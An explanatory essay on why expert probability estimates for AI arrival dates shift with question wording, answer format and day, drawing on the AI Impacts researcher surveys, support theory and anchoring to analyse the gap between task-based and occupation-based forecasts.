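# Why probability estimates for AI timelines change with the wording of the question and the day, and how to make them steadier

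## What a probability for an AI date means, and three ways it can be unstable

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every task that human workers do. Ajeya Cotra, who had spent more than a year building a model of when very powerful AI might arrive, wrote in 2022 that her own probabilities had changed quite a lot during that work. She said she would have given meaningfully different answers on a different day or if the question had been framed differently.

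Cotra's model projects when AI developers will have enough computing power to match some anchor point, typically an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call it the most influential framework of its type in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review of the field for RAND, a policy research organization. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the human authors directed and checked it. Most of the forecasts they cover concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mainly mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Besides building such models, forecasters survey AI researchers, pool many people's guesses on prediction markets and crowd platforms, or extend measured trends. For example, the length of task that an AI agent can finish half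 the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026, the pooled forecast on the platform Metaculus was about 2033, under criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

All of these methods still require personal judgment. Somebody has to choose the inputs to a computing-power model, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in some of them shift the resulting date by decades.

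### Degrees of belief and the curve they form

When a forecaster gives a 35% chance of some AI milestone by 2032, the 35% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that measures how strongly someone expects an event. It is not a frequency, since there are no past arrivals to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a classic way to define such a number, due to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A person's probability is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event. At 35%, she would buy or sell for $35 a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives by 2032. She need not actually bet, and for some events, such as the end of the world, the winnings would be of little use.

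A probability for every future year gives a cumulative curve, a line showing how likely it is that the milestone has arrived by each year. The line can never fall, because whatever has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2036. Here are five points on an invented curve, drawn up at the end of 2026:

| By the end of | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 | 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 10% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

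The median year is the year by which the curve reaches 50%, here 2036. It need not be the most likely year. This curve climbs fastest between 2028 and 2032, by more than six percentage points a year, so the most likely years come well before the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the decisive speed-up to 2028, but 2027 remained his most likely year, and the scenario kept 2027. The invented curve stops at 90%, and the remaining 10% covers arrival after 2076 and no arrival at all.

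There are two common ways to ask a person for points on her curve. A fixed-years question asks for the probability by a given year, while a fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which the probability reaches a given level. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that first appeared in 2016, fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and let respondents pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave half of its respondents each format.

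Suppose the invented forecaster is asked both questions. Her probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead are 50%, 70% and 90%. Her years for 10%, 50% and 90% are 2028, 2036 and 2076. She read both sets of answers off the same line, starting from the years for the first set and from the percentages for the second, so they have to agree wherever they overlap. Coherence means that all of a person's probabilities agree with one another in this way, under the rules of probability.

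Suppose she names 2036 as her 50% year, but says 30% when someone asks for the chance of arrival by 2036. If she treats both numbers as fair prices, a bettor can buy a $100 ticket from her for $30 and sell her an identical one for $50. The payouts cancel, so she loses $20 whether or not AI arrives by 2036. The philosopher Frank Ramsey noted in the 1920s that people with incoherent probabilities are open to this kind of trade. He thought it absurd that such a person's decisions would vary with "the precise form in which the options were offered".

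She could reply that she never had a single price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for people with imprecise probabilities, who would buy the ticket only at $30 or less and sell it only at $50 or more. Nobody could then trade with her for a guaranteed profit. Her opinion about 2036 would be a range from 30% to 50%, and her mistake would be reporting only one end of it.

### Wording, format and day

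Cotra's remark covers several different things that can happen to an answer.

A change of wording can change the event being forecast. Surveys have used "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for two different milestones. In Müller and Bostrom's version, as Sarma and colleagues report it, machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In Grace and colleagues' much stricter version, unaided machines must do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecaster can give different dates for the two without contradiction. Dates can also differ for when a capability exists in a laboratory, when ordinary products use it, and when it affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Readers can easily confuse these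 events. The RAND review itself describes one survey milestone, the full automation of labor, as requiring economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues had told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

When the forecaster gave 50% and then 30% for 2036, the milestone, the year and her evidence were the same, and only the question's format, the blank she had to fill in, had changed. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is put when the matter asked about is the same. When the wording changes too, it is sometimes hard to tell whether the question still describes the same event. If it does, a gap between the dates people give is a framing effect, but if it describes a different event, the gap may be reasonable. People disagree about which is true of the researcher surveys.

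A person's probability can also change from day to day. Someone who has learned nothing new can answer the same question, in the same format, with 50% on Monday and 40% on Thursday. This is occasion noise, and to detect it researchers have to ask the same person again before much has happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes second answers from 49 people who had taken part in a 2016 survey. But about three years of AI progress separated the two rounds, so a changed answer could reflect occasion noise or new information.

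Disagreement between people is a separate matter. Two forecasters can each hold a coherent curve, repeat it every week, and still have medians thirty years apart. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with similar training and the same data are often far apart on timelines. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent saw only one format, so the evidence for a framing effect is a gap between two groups, not inconsistent answers from the same person. It is still decent evidence, because the researchers assigned the formats at random, so ordinary disagreement should be spread about evenly across both groups.

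Changing one's mind for a reason is not a fault either. Under the standard rule, conditioning, a person who learns some evidence should adopt the probability she had previously assigned to the event *given* that evidence. Sometimes the evidence is just that time has passed without the event. Suppose the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2036 and the milestone has not arrived. Under her original forecast, her chance of arrival by 2046 should then drop from 70% to 40% (the 20 points between 2036 and 2046, out of the 50 that remain), and her median should move to somewhere after 2046.

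News can also move forecasts earlier. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months and listed its reasons. (An automated coder is AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.) Because the group published its reasons, the change seems to be a justified update. We couldn't tell from the two dates alone how much of the shift came from evidence and how much from day-to-day variation in judgment.

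### Why long-range AI forecasts are hard to score

Ideally, we would judge forecasters by waiting to see who was right, as we can every day with the weather. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million American rain probabilities, from three providers, against what fell at 734 stations over two years. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains 30% of the times she says 30%, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The Brier score, a common summary of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

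With that many cases, errors are easy to find. In the cooler half of the year, The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven days ahead gave an average 16.6% chance of rain or snow, which fell 21.7% of the time. For eight days ahead, the average forecast jumped to 23.9%, while the observed rate was 21.6%. An earlier study by Bickel and Kim found that the same company artificially avoided forecasts of 50%. A provider can use such results to correct its forecasts, then check the correction against the next month's weather. Forecasters can also be reliable when they use subjective judgment, as Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported of American weather forecasters in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*.

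There is no comparable way to check a probability for an AI date. A given capability arrives for the first time only once, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 30% was good, because 30% allows for either result. The outcome may also be decades away. Sarma and colleagues found no resolved AGI forecasts by which to judge forecasters. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Narrower questions do resolve, such as whether a system will reach a given test score by a given year, but someone can be well calibrated on those and badly calibrated on the arrival of AGI.

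People may not agree on whether the event has happened. Anthropic, an AI developer, predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that phrase more precisely before the prediction could be judged true or false. It put the chance at around 6% under its definition, and a looser definition would have made the probability higher.

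Some checks on a probability can be made before the outcome is known. One is coherence, since a person's probabilities for 2036 can contradict each other long before 2036. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out another, for telling justified updating from excess movement. They reason that someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a person who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

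For example, suppose you toss a coin twice. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If you get heads and then tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, a movement of 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and either sequence that starts with tails gives 1/16. The average over the four sequences is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

Forecasters tend to revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found on average 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. Some of the excess may come from overreaction to real news rather than from occasion noise.

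For one person's AI timeline, though, the test is weak. Starting from 50%, the squared changes must total more than 2.69 before a single series of probabilities fails at the 95% level. A swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so a forecaster could make nearly seventy such swings and still pass. Augenblick and Rabin suspect from simulations that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31, which still allows more than thirty. If she publishes only an expected date, there is no limit on how much she can revise it, because any sequence of revisions would be likely under some pattern of incoming evidence.

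## Tasks or occupations: two descriptions of full automation, decades apart

The effect of wording is easier to detect in a large group than in one person, because a survey team can randomly assign people different versions of a question. The research group AI Impacts has done this since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It asked some AI researchers when machines will outperform human workers at every task, and others when machines will do so at every occupation. The dates given for occupations were 69 to 104 years later.

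### Who answered, and how the team combined the answers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues first wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 round drew replies from 738 people, 17% of those contacted. For 2023 the team widened the search to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AI risk.

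People who ignored the invitation may still differ from those who accepted. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Such differences could shift every date in the survey, but they can't easily explain a gap between two questions, because the team assigned the questions at random among people who had already agreed to take part.

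The 2023 survey received 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Half of all respondents gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. The second format produced later dates, but in both formats each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. The survey's headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. A typical respondent might not give even odds for that year. For example, if one person's curve is at 95% in 2047 and another's is at 5%, their average is 50%.

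### The definitions and the dates

The tasks question used the strict definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which unaided machines must do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The other group read about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do "the task" at lower cost and to a higher standard than people. Both groups were to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

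HLMI seems to imply FAOL. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, and the FAOL definition itself calls a whole occupation "the task". If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks that make up surgery or any other job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability should be at least as high by any given year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives another reason to expect this order, because it asked when HLMI would *exist*, whereas FAOL requires only that suitable machines *could* be built.

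The answers came out in the opposite order in all three rounds:

| Round | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

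Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, but a large gap between the two remained. The FAOL dates are less certain because fewer people answered that question. Among respondents who named years, Grace and colleagues estimated that the 50% date for FAOL had come about 38 years closer, with a confidence interval from 13 to 62 years.

The size of the gap also depends on how the team processed the answers. The fixed-year questions went no more than 50 years ahead, so for respondents who answered them, a date like 2116 comes from extending the fitted curves. The statistician's choices matter even more for later dates. Adamczewski (2024) reran the team's method on the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and got 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL and 2843 for an 80% chance.

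But the gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski lists. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities for 20 years ahead, the medians were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In the organization's October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that the results were coming soon.

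### Could the two groups have answered different questions?

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. They would call it a framing effect only to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, so it matters how else the two questions differed and how respondents understood them.

Only the HLMI question includes the explicit assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or other catastrophe to halt research could sensibly give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI, because her FAOL answer has to allow for that possibility.

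She would have to be very pessimistic, however. In Adamczewski's rerun, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, and by then HLMI has passed 50%. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least the chance that science stays undisrupted until then, multiplied by the chance of HLMI if it does. That product can be at most 20%, so the chance of undisrupted science has to be below roughly 40%, and the average researcher would have to put more than 60% on a major disruption within 28 years. The survey had no question about this, but that seems implausibly high, and many respondents probably didn't weigh the clause that carefully. The clause may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

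Another possibility is that respondents thought about whether firms would replace their workers, which could take decades longer than making the machines. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and the RAND reviewers read it that way. But respondents would have had to overlook clear instructions. In the 2022 questionnaire, the occupations group was told at the start to think about feasibility and was reminded a few lines later.

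In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The respondents' examples count against this as the main cause of the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, each respondent had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, some of whom do delicate manual work, came third with 56. Management and the arts completed the top five, which included no manual trades. Respondents may have favored jobs like their own, but most were evidently not thinking of manual trades.

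A broader version of the same idea is harder to dismiss. People may not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A "task" can suggest something short and well specified, such as transcribing a recording. A manager or a scientist also has to decide what needs doing, notice when a plan has gone wrong and take responsibility for the result. Someone who doesn't count these as tasks can expect HLMI decades before FAOL without contradicting herself. The definition of HLMI doesn't support her reading, since it says *every* task, but she may not have considered how much that covers.

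Another estimate in the survey of when AI will reach human level is closer to the HLMI dates than to the FAOL dates. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then calculated how long the remaining distance would take at the same rate. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This does little to resolve the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because an area such as speech recognition is closer to a task than to an occupation. Someone who thinks occupations are much harder to automate than tasks could accept all three numbers.

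### The effect of thinking about particular jobs

The two groups also reached their final question differently. In 2022, the HLMI group answered it on the first page of questions. The FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named the occupation they expected to be automated last, gave dates for it, and finally gave dates for all occupations together.

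AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes the median answers to each of these steps. The table shows them for respondents who named years:

| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
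| Occupation among the last to be automated | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 100 |

The dates for all occupations are almost the same as for the last occupation. (The 2018 journal paper gives 100 years rather than 90 for a 50% chance of FAOL, which would make the two sets of dates identical.) Many people seem to have repeated their previous answer, and they had good reason to, because all occupations become automatable exactly when the last one does.

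The later rounds fit this too. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, among respondents who named years, the 50% date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved about 38 years earlier. The date for truck drivers hardly changed.

By contrast, the HLMI group doesn't seem to have thought much about the hardest cases. Its median for a 50% chance of machines doing *every* task was 40 years, while the other group's median for AI researchers alone was 50 years. Since "every task" includes the tasks of AI researchers, HLMI can't arrive before machines can do those tasks.

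The FAOL dates might be the more considered ones, since those respondents had worked through some difficult examples. But people who have just picked the hardest job they can think of may also exaggerate how long it will take to automate. The date for that job shifted a lot between 2022 and 2023, which is some reason to distrust it.

### What support theory predicts

A well-known psychological theory deals with this kind of effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people judge the same event more or less likely depending on its description. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description gets more *support* the more evidence for it comes to mind. If *A* and *B* describe the two possible outcomes, and *s* stands for support, then

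judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Listing some of the ways an event can happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to make the event seem more likely, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the listed ones easier to imagine. For example, people tend to think a death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

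This seems at first to predict the opposite of what the survey found. The FAOL group got a more detailed description of full automation, so they should have found it more likely and given earlier dates.

But according to the theory, detail makes an event seem more likely when the event can happen in several alternative ways. Full automation instead requires surgeons, AI researchers and everyone else to all be replaceable. It can fail in several ways, since machines might fall short at surgery, AI research, or whichever job the respondent thinks is hardest. Questions about those jobs unpack the failure, so they should make full automation seem less likely.

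Suppose a researcher is considering whether all occupations will be automatable by 2073. At first, "all occupations will be automatable" and "some job will still need a human" each have a support of 4, so her probability for full automation is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. Then she thinks about surgeons, her own work and the hardest job she knows. If the support for "some job will still need a human" grows to 12, her probability falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 25%. Her median year moves later, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

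So support theory can explain the direction of the gap if the examples made people think of failures. That is plausible for a question about the last job to be automated, but less clear for truck drivers, whom the median respondent in 2016 expected to be replaceable within about ten years. The gap is only weak evidence for the theory, because if the dates had come out the other way round, someone could have said that the examples unpacked the successes instead.

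### An experiment that could separate the explanations

We can't tell from this survey which explanation is right. Everyone asked about occupations had gone through the examples and was not told to assume undisrupted science, while everyone asked about tasks was told to assume it and had not gone through those examples. Because respondents were randomly assigned, we can conclude that the differences between the two versions together produced the gap, but not how much each difference contributed.

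An experiment could vary three things separately: whether respondents are asked about "every task" or "every occupation", whether they first go through the specific jobs, and whether they get the instruction about science. If as many people responded as answered these two questions in 2023, and they were split evenly among the eight possible versions, each version would get about 310 answers, more than the FAOL question got in all of 2022.

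If people gave much later dates for HLMI after first thinking about the last job to be automated, the examples would be the main cause. If they still gave later dates for occupations with no examples and identical instructions, the cause would have to be how they understand the words. To check that directly, the team could ask the same people for both dates, and then ask whether machines that do every task could also do every job. People who say no have dated two different events, while those who say yes but gave HLMI an earlier date have contradicted themselves.

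### Three wordings of a question about extinction

A change of wording doesn't always make such a large difference. The 2023 survey also had three versions of a question about catastrophe, and each respondent got one of them at random. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the answers were as follows:

| Cause of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
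|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers aren't fully coherent either. The median and mean estimates were higher for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI advances. The first is one kind of the second, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

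Still, the differences between the extinction questions are small next to the gap between HLMI and FAOL. For 20 years ahead, the median probability of HLMI was fifteen times that of FAOL, and the mean was nearly three times as high. For extinction, the highest median was twice the lowest, and the highest mean was about a third above the lowest. The extinction questions differed by only a phrase, and no series of examples preceded just one of them. This is weak evidence that the examples, or the shift from tasks to occupations, did more to separate HLMI from FAOL than small differences in wording would, since extinction and automation are very different subjects.

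Grace argues in the FAQ that the survey's finding of a median risk of at least 5% is robust because it holds across all the versions. Every respondent also gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI, with human extinction as the example, and the median was again 5%. The means are less stable, since the mean for this question was 9%, about half the mean for losing control of AI. Medians can hide such differences when many people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%.

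### Most papers give only the earlier date

Grace and colleagues report both the HLMI and the FAOL dates in their abstract, but other writers tend to give only one. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Six gave a date for HLMI alone, one gave dates for both, and the other 13 gave neither. The news site VentureBeat likewise introduced the HLMI dates with "Most notably".

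Seven articles are a small sample, and there are decent reasons to prefer HLMI. More than twice as many people answered that question, and it is closer to what most writers mean by AGI. But someone who reads only that researchers expect a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 won't learn that other researchers, randomly assigned to a question about occupations, put that date at 2116. Adamczewski thinks most readers will remember only one number however carefully the survey team presents two, so he recommends combining the answers to both questions into one estimate.

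## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The questions about tasks and occupations differed in several ways, so the gap between their answers is hard to interpret. The same survey, AI Impacts (2022), contains a cleaner comparison. It gave everyone who was asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the same definition but worded the question in two ways. Half were asked "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other half were asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The event is the same in both versions, so a consistent gap between the answers is a framing effect.

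### The gap in the 2023 answers

In 2023, 875 people named years for HLMI, and a separate random group of 837 gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues averaged the fitted curves within each group. The average reached 50% after 17 years for those who named years and after 34 years for those who gave probabilities. This gap is larger than the 13 years by which the survey's combined date moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

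Fitted curves and averages can create odd effects of their own, so it's worth checking the raw answers. These are the medians that Adamczewski lists for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

| Milestone | Years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Probability within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 / 20 / 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
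| FAOL | 40 / 70 / 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The two formats are directly comparable here. If half of a group have a 50% date within the next 20 years, half of them think HLMI is at least 50% likely by then, so the group's median probability for 20 years ahead should be 50%. The people who gave probabilities had a median of 30% for that date. Their medians reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, while the people who named years had median dates of 5 and 20 years for the same probabilities.

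The FAOL answers are more consistent than they first look. People asked for a year put the 50% date 70 years away, while people asked for a probability gave a median of only 10% for 50 years ahead. Both answers could fit a single curve that climbs from 10% to 50% between the fiftieth year and the seventieth. The people who named years also put the 10% date 40 years away, and a straight line from there to their 50% date passes through about 23% at 50 years, compared with the other group's 10%. The straight line is only a guess about what they would have answered, but the two groups were fairly close on the 10% date, which was 40 years away in one format and 50 in the other.

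The gap is large even compared with the usual disagreement among researchers. Adamczewski found that the median person who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on retail sales jobs being automated by 2043. About 85% of the people who named years gave 2043 or earlier as the date by which the chance would reach 50%.

### Other surveys, and a flatter curve

The 2016 round of the survey had already found the effect. AI Impacts reports that the median date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 40 years away, but the median probability they gave for HLMI within 40 years was 30%. The two answers can be compared directly because a typing error made the survey ask about 40 years instead of 50, the figure used in the questions on occupations. Later rounds kept 40 for consistency. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2022.

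While preparing the 2016 survey, the team also tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Like the AI researchers, these workers gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities. AI Impacts' short page *Chance date bias* named the effect but called the evidence for it "modest" and said the organization had not seen the bias elsewhere.

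The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Levermore (2023), who scored these forecasts, doubted that the effect was consistent. He sampled ten tasks and judged that the people who gave probabilities were later on five, the same on three and earlier on two. (One of his five, transcribing speech, looks misclassified. The median probability for ten years ahead was 65%, while the other group's 50% date was ten years away, so the people who gave probabilities were earlier.)

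The medians for all 32 tasks allow a fuller check. In 33 cases, the date that one group named for a 50% or 90% chance was exactly 10, 20 or 50 years away, so the other group had given a probability for the same date. The table shows how often that probability was lower, which means a later forecast:

| Chance, from people who named years | Cases | Other group's probability was lower | The same | Higher |
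|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The effect is patchy at 50%, as Levermore suspected, but nearly universal and often large at 90%. For example, the people who named years gave a 90% chance that machines would answer simple factual questions better than an expert within ten years, while the people who gave probabilities put it at 50%. Each of these medians comes from at most about 22 people, so any single one could be a fluke, but 14 out of 16 is unlikely to be chance.

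For these tasks, the answers from people who gave probabilities formed a flatter curve, which gives later dates for high probabilities even if the 50% date stays the same. For HLMI, however, the whole curve moved, including the 10% date.

In a later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would exist that has experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. They used both formats and found no significant difference between them in people's median forecasts (*p* = .882), so the survey does not replicate the delay. Its raw answers do show some flattening. Researchers who named years gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Those who gave probabilities said 25% by 2034, slightly above the 18% on a straight line between the first group's 2030 and 2050 answers,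 but only 70% by 2100. The public's answers had the same pattern.

We shouldn't read too much into the missing delay. The fixed-years question didn't ask about any year between 2034 and 2100, so we can't tell much about where the median falls between them. The wording may also affect opinions about machine experience differently from forecasts of what machines can do.

### What might cause the gap

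These surveys can't settle why the gap exists, but the answers do count against some explanations.

One possible explanation is that people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a question shows them, a habit the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described in 2005. The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four periods, the last being the time after year 40. Somebody with no idea when HLMI will arrive might give each period a quarter of her probability, and so answer 25%, 50% and 75%. If she did have an opinion, her answers would fall between that opinion and the even split.

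This explanation works well for the easier tasks. If people are really 90% sure that a task will be feasible within ten years, a pull toward 25% would lower their answers a lot, and the curve would flatten.

The even-spreading theory fails for HLMI. Drawing straight lines between the dates given by people who named years yields probabilities of about 23%, 50% and 77% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. These are almost exactly an even split, so even spreading should have barely changed the answers, but the people asked for probabilities gave medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. For FAOL the theory predicts the wrong direction, since even spreading should have raised those very low probabilities. If people did spread their probability evenly on that question, a stronger effect must have lowered their answers.

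Rounding may also contribute to the gap. Adamczewski notes that many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. At least 15% of those who gave probabilities for FAOL said 0% even for 50 years ahead, and more than a quarter gave retail sales jobs a 100% chance of being automatable by 2073. Rounding 3% down to 0% makes a forecast later, so rounding probably adds to the gap for milestones that seem remote. But it can't explain the HLMI medians. Someone who thinks the probability is 50% or more and rounds to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 will say 50% or 100%, not 30%. For the median to drop from 50% to 30%, many people would have to report a probability well below what they believe.

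Some people probably misread the fixed-years question. It asks for cumulative probabilities, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people (196 according to an appendix to the paper) whose probabilities fell over time. They also discarded some sets of answers that added up to 100, apparently from people who had divided their probability among the blanks.

Such a misreading can also go undetected. Suppose a respondent's real cumulative probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years are 10%, 30% and 60%, but she thinks each blank asks about the period since the previous date. She writes 10%, 20% and 30%. Those numbers rise, so they look valid, and her answer is counted as a 30% chance within 50 years instead of 60%. This could explain part of the delay at the second and third dates. It can't explain the HLMI gap at ten years, because both readings give the same answer for the first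 date.

The fixed-probabilities question encourages people to assume that the milestone will arrive. Someone who sees a 20% chance that it never will can't name a year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived. Dreksler and colleagues didn't let people answer "never" in this format, and they warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier. In a separate question, the AI researchers they surveyed gave a mean probability of 29% that no AI system would ever have subjective experience.

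Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could type "never", but hardly any did. The team recorded that answer as 100 million years, so a few such answers can dominate an average. The mean time to a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years, which is what four "never" answers among 875 people would produce. The mean time to a 50% chance was about 1,300 years, so apparently nobody answered "never" there. Perhaps almost everyone was confident that HLMI would come eventually, but a blank labeled "years" may also have discouraged people from answering "never". This could make the 90% dates too early and the curve too steep, but it explains less about the 50% dates.

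That leaves anchoring, the tendency to start from some number and adjust it too little. A person looking for her 50% year may start from the present, move outward, and stop at the first year that seems plausible. A person looking for the probability within 20 years may start from zero, since HLMI doesn't exist yet, and stop at the first plausible percentage. If both stop too soon, the year is too early and the probability is too low, which implies a later date. This is the pattern for HLMI. Anchoring could also explain the steeper curves, if people settle on a 50% year and then don't move far enough from it to find their 10% and 90% years.

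Anchoring fits the data best, but partly because it is so flexible. Someone could equally argue that people anchor on the years in the question, which stop at 50 and so should have made FAOL seem closer. A better test would vary the years offered. One group could give probabilities for 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, and another for 20, 40 and 80. Both groups would give a probability for year 20, so any difference there would come from the other years listed. If even spreading is right, answers for year 20 should move toward 75% in the first group and toward 25% in the second. If the two groups gave the same answer for year 20, that would be evidence against both even spreading and anchoring on the listed years, but not against anchoring on zero.

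### Which format identifies good forecasters

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. Asking respondents for consistent answers wouldn't help the researchers choose between the formats, because a respondent could remove a contradiction by changing either answer.

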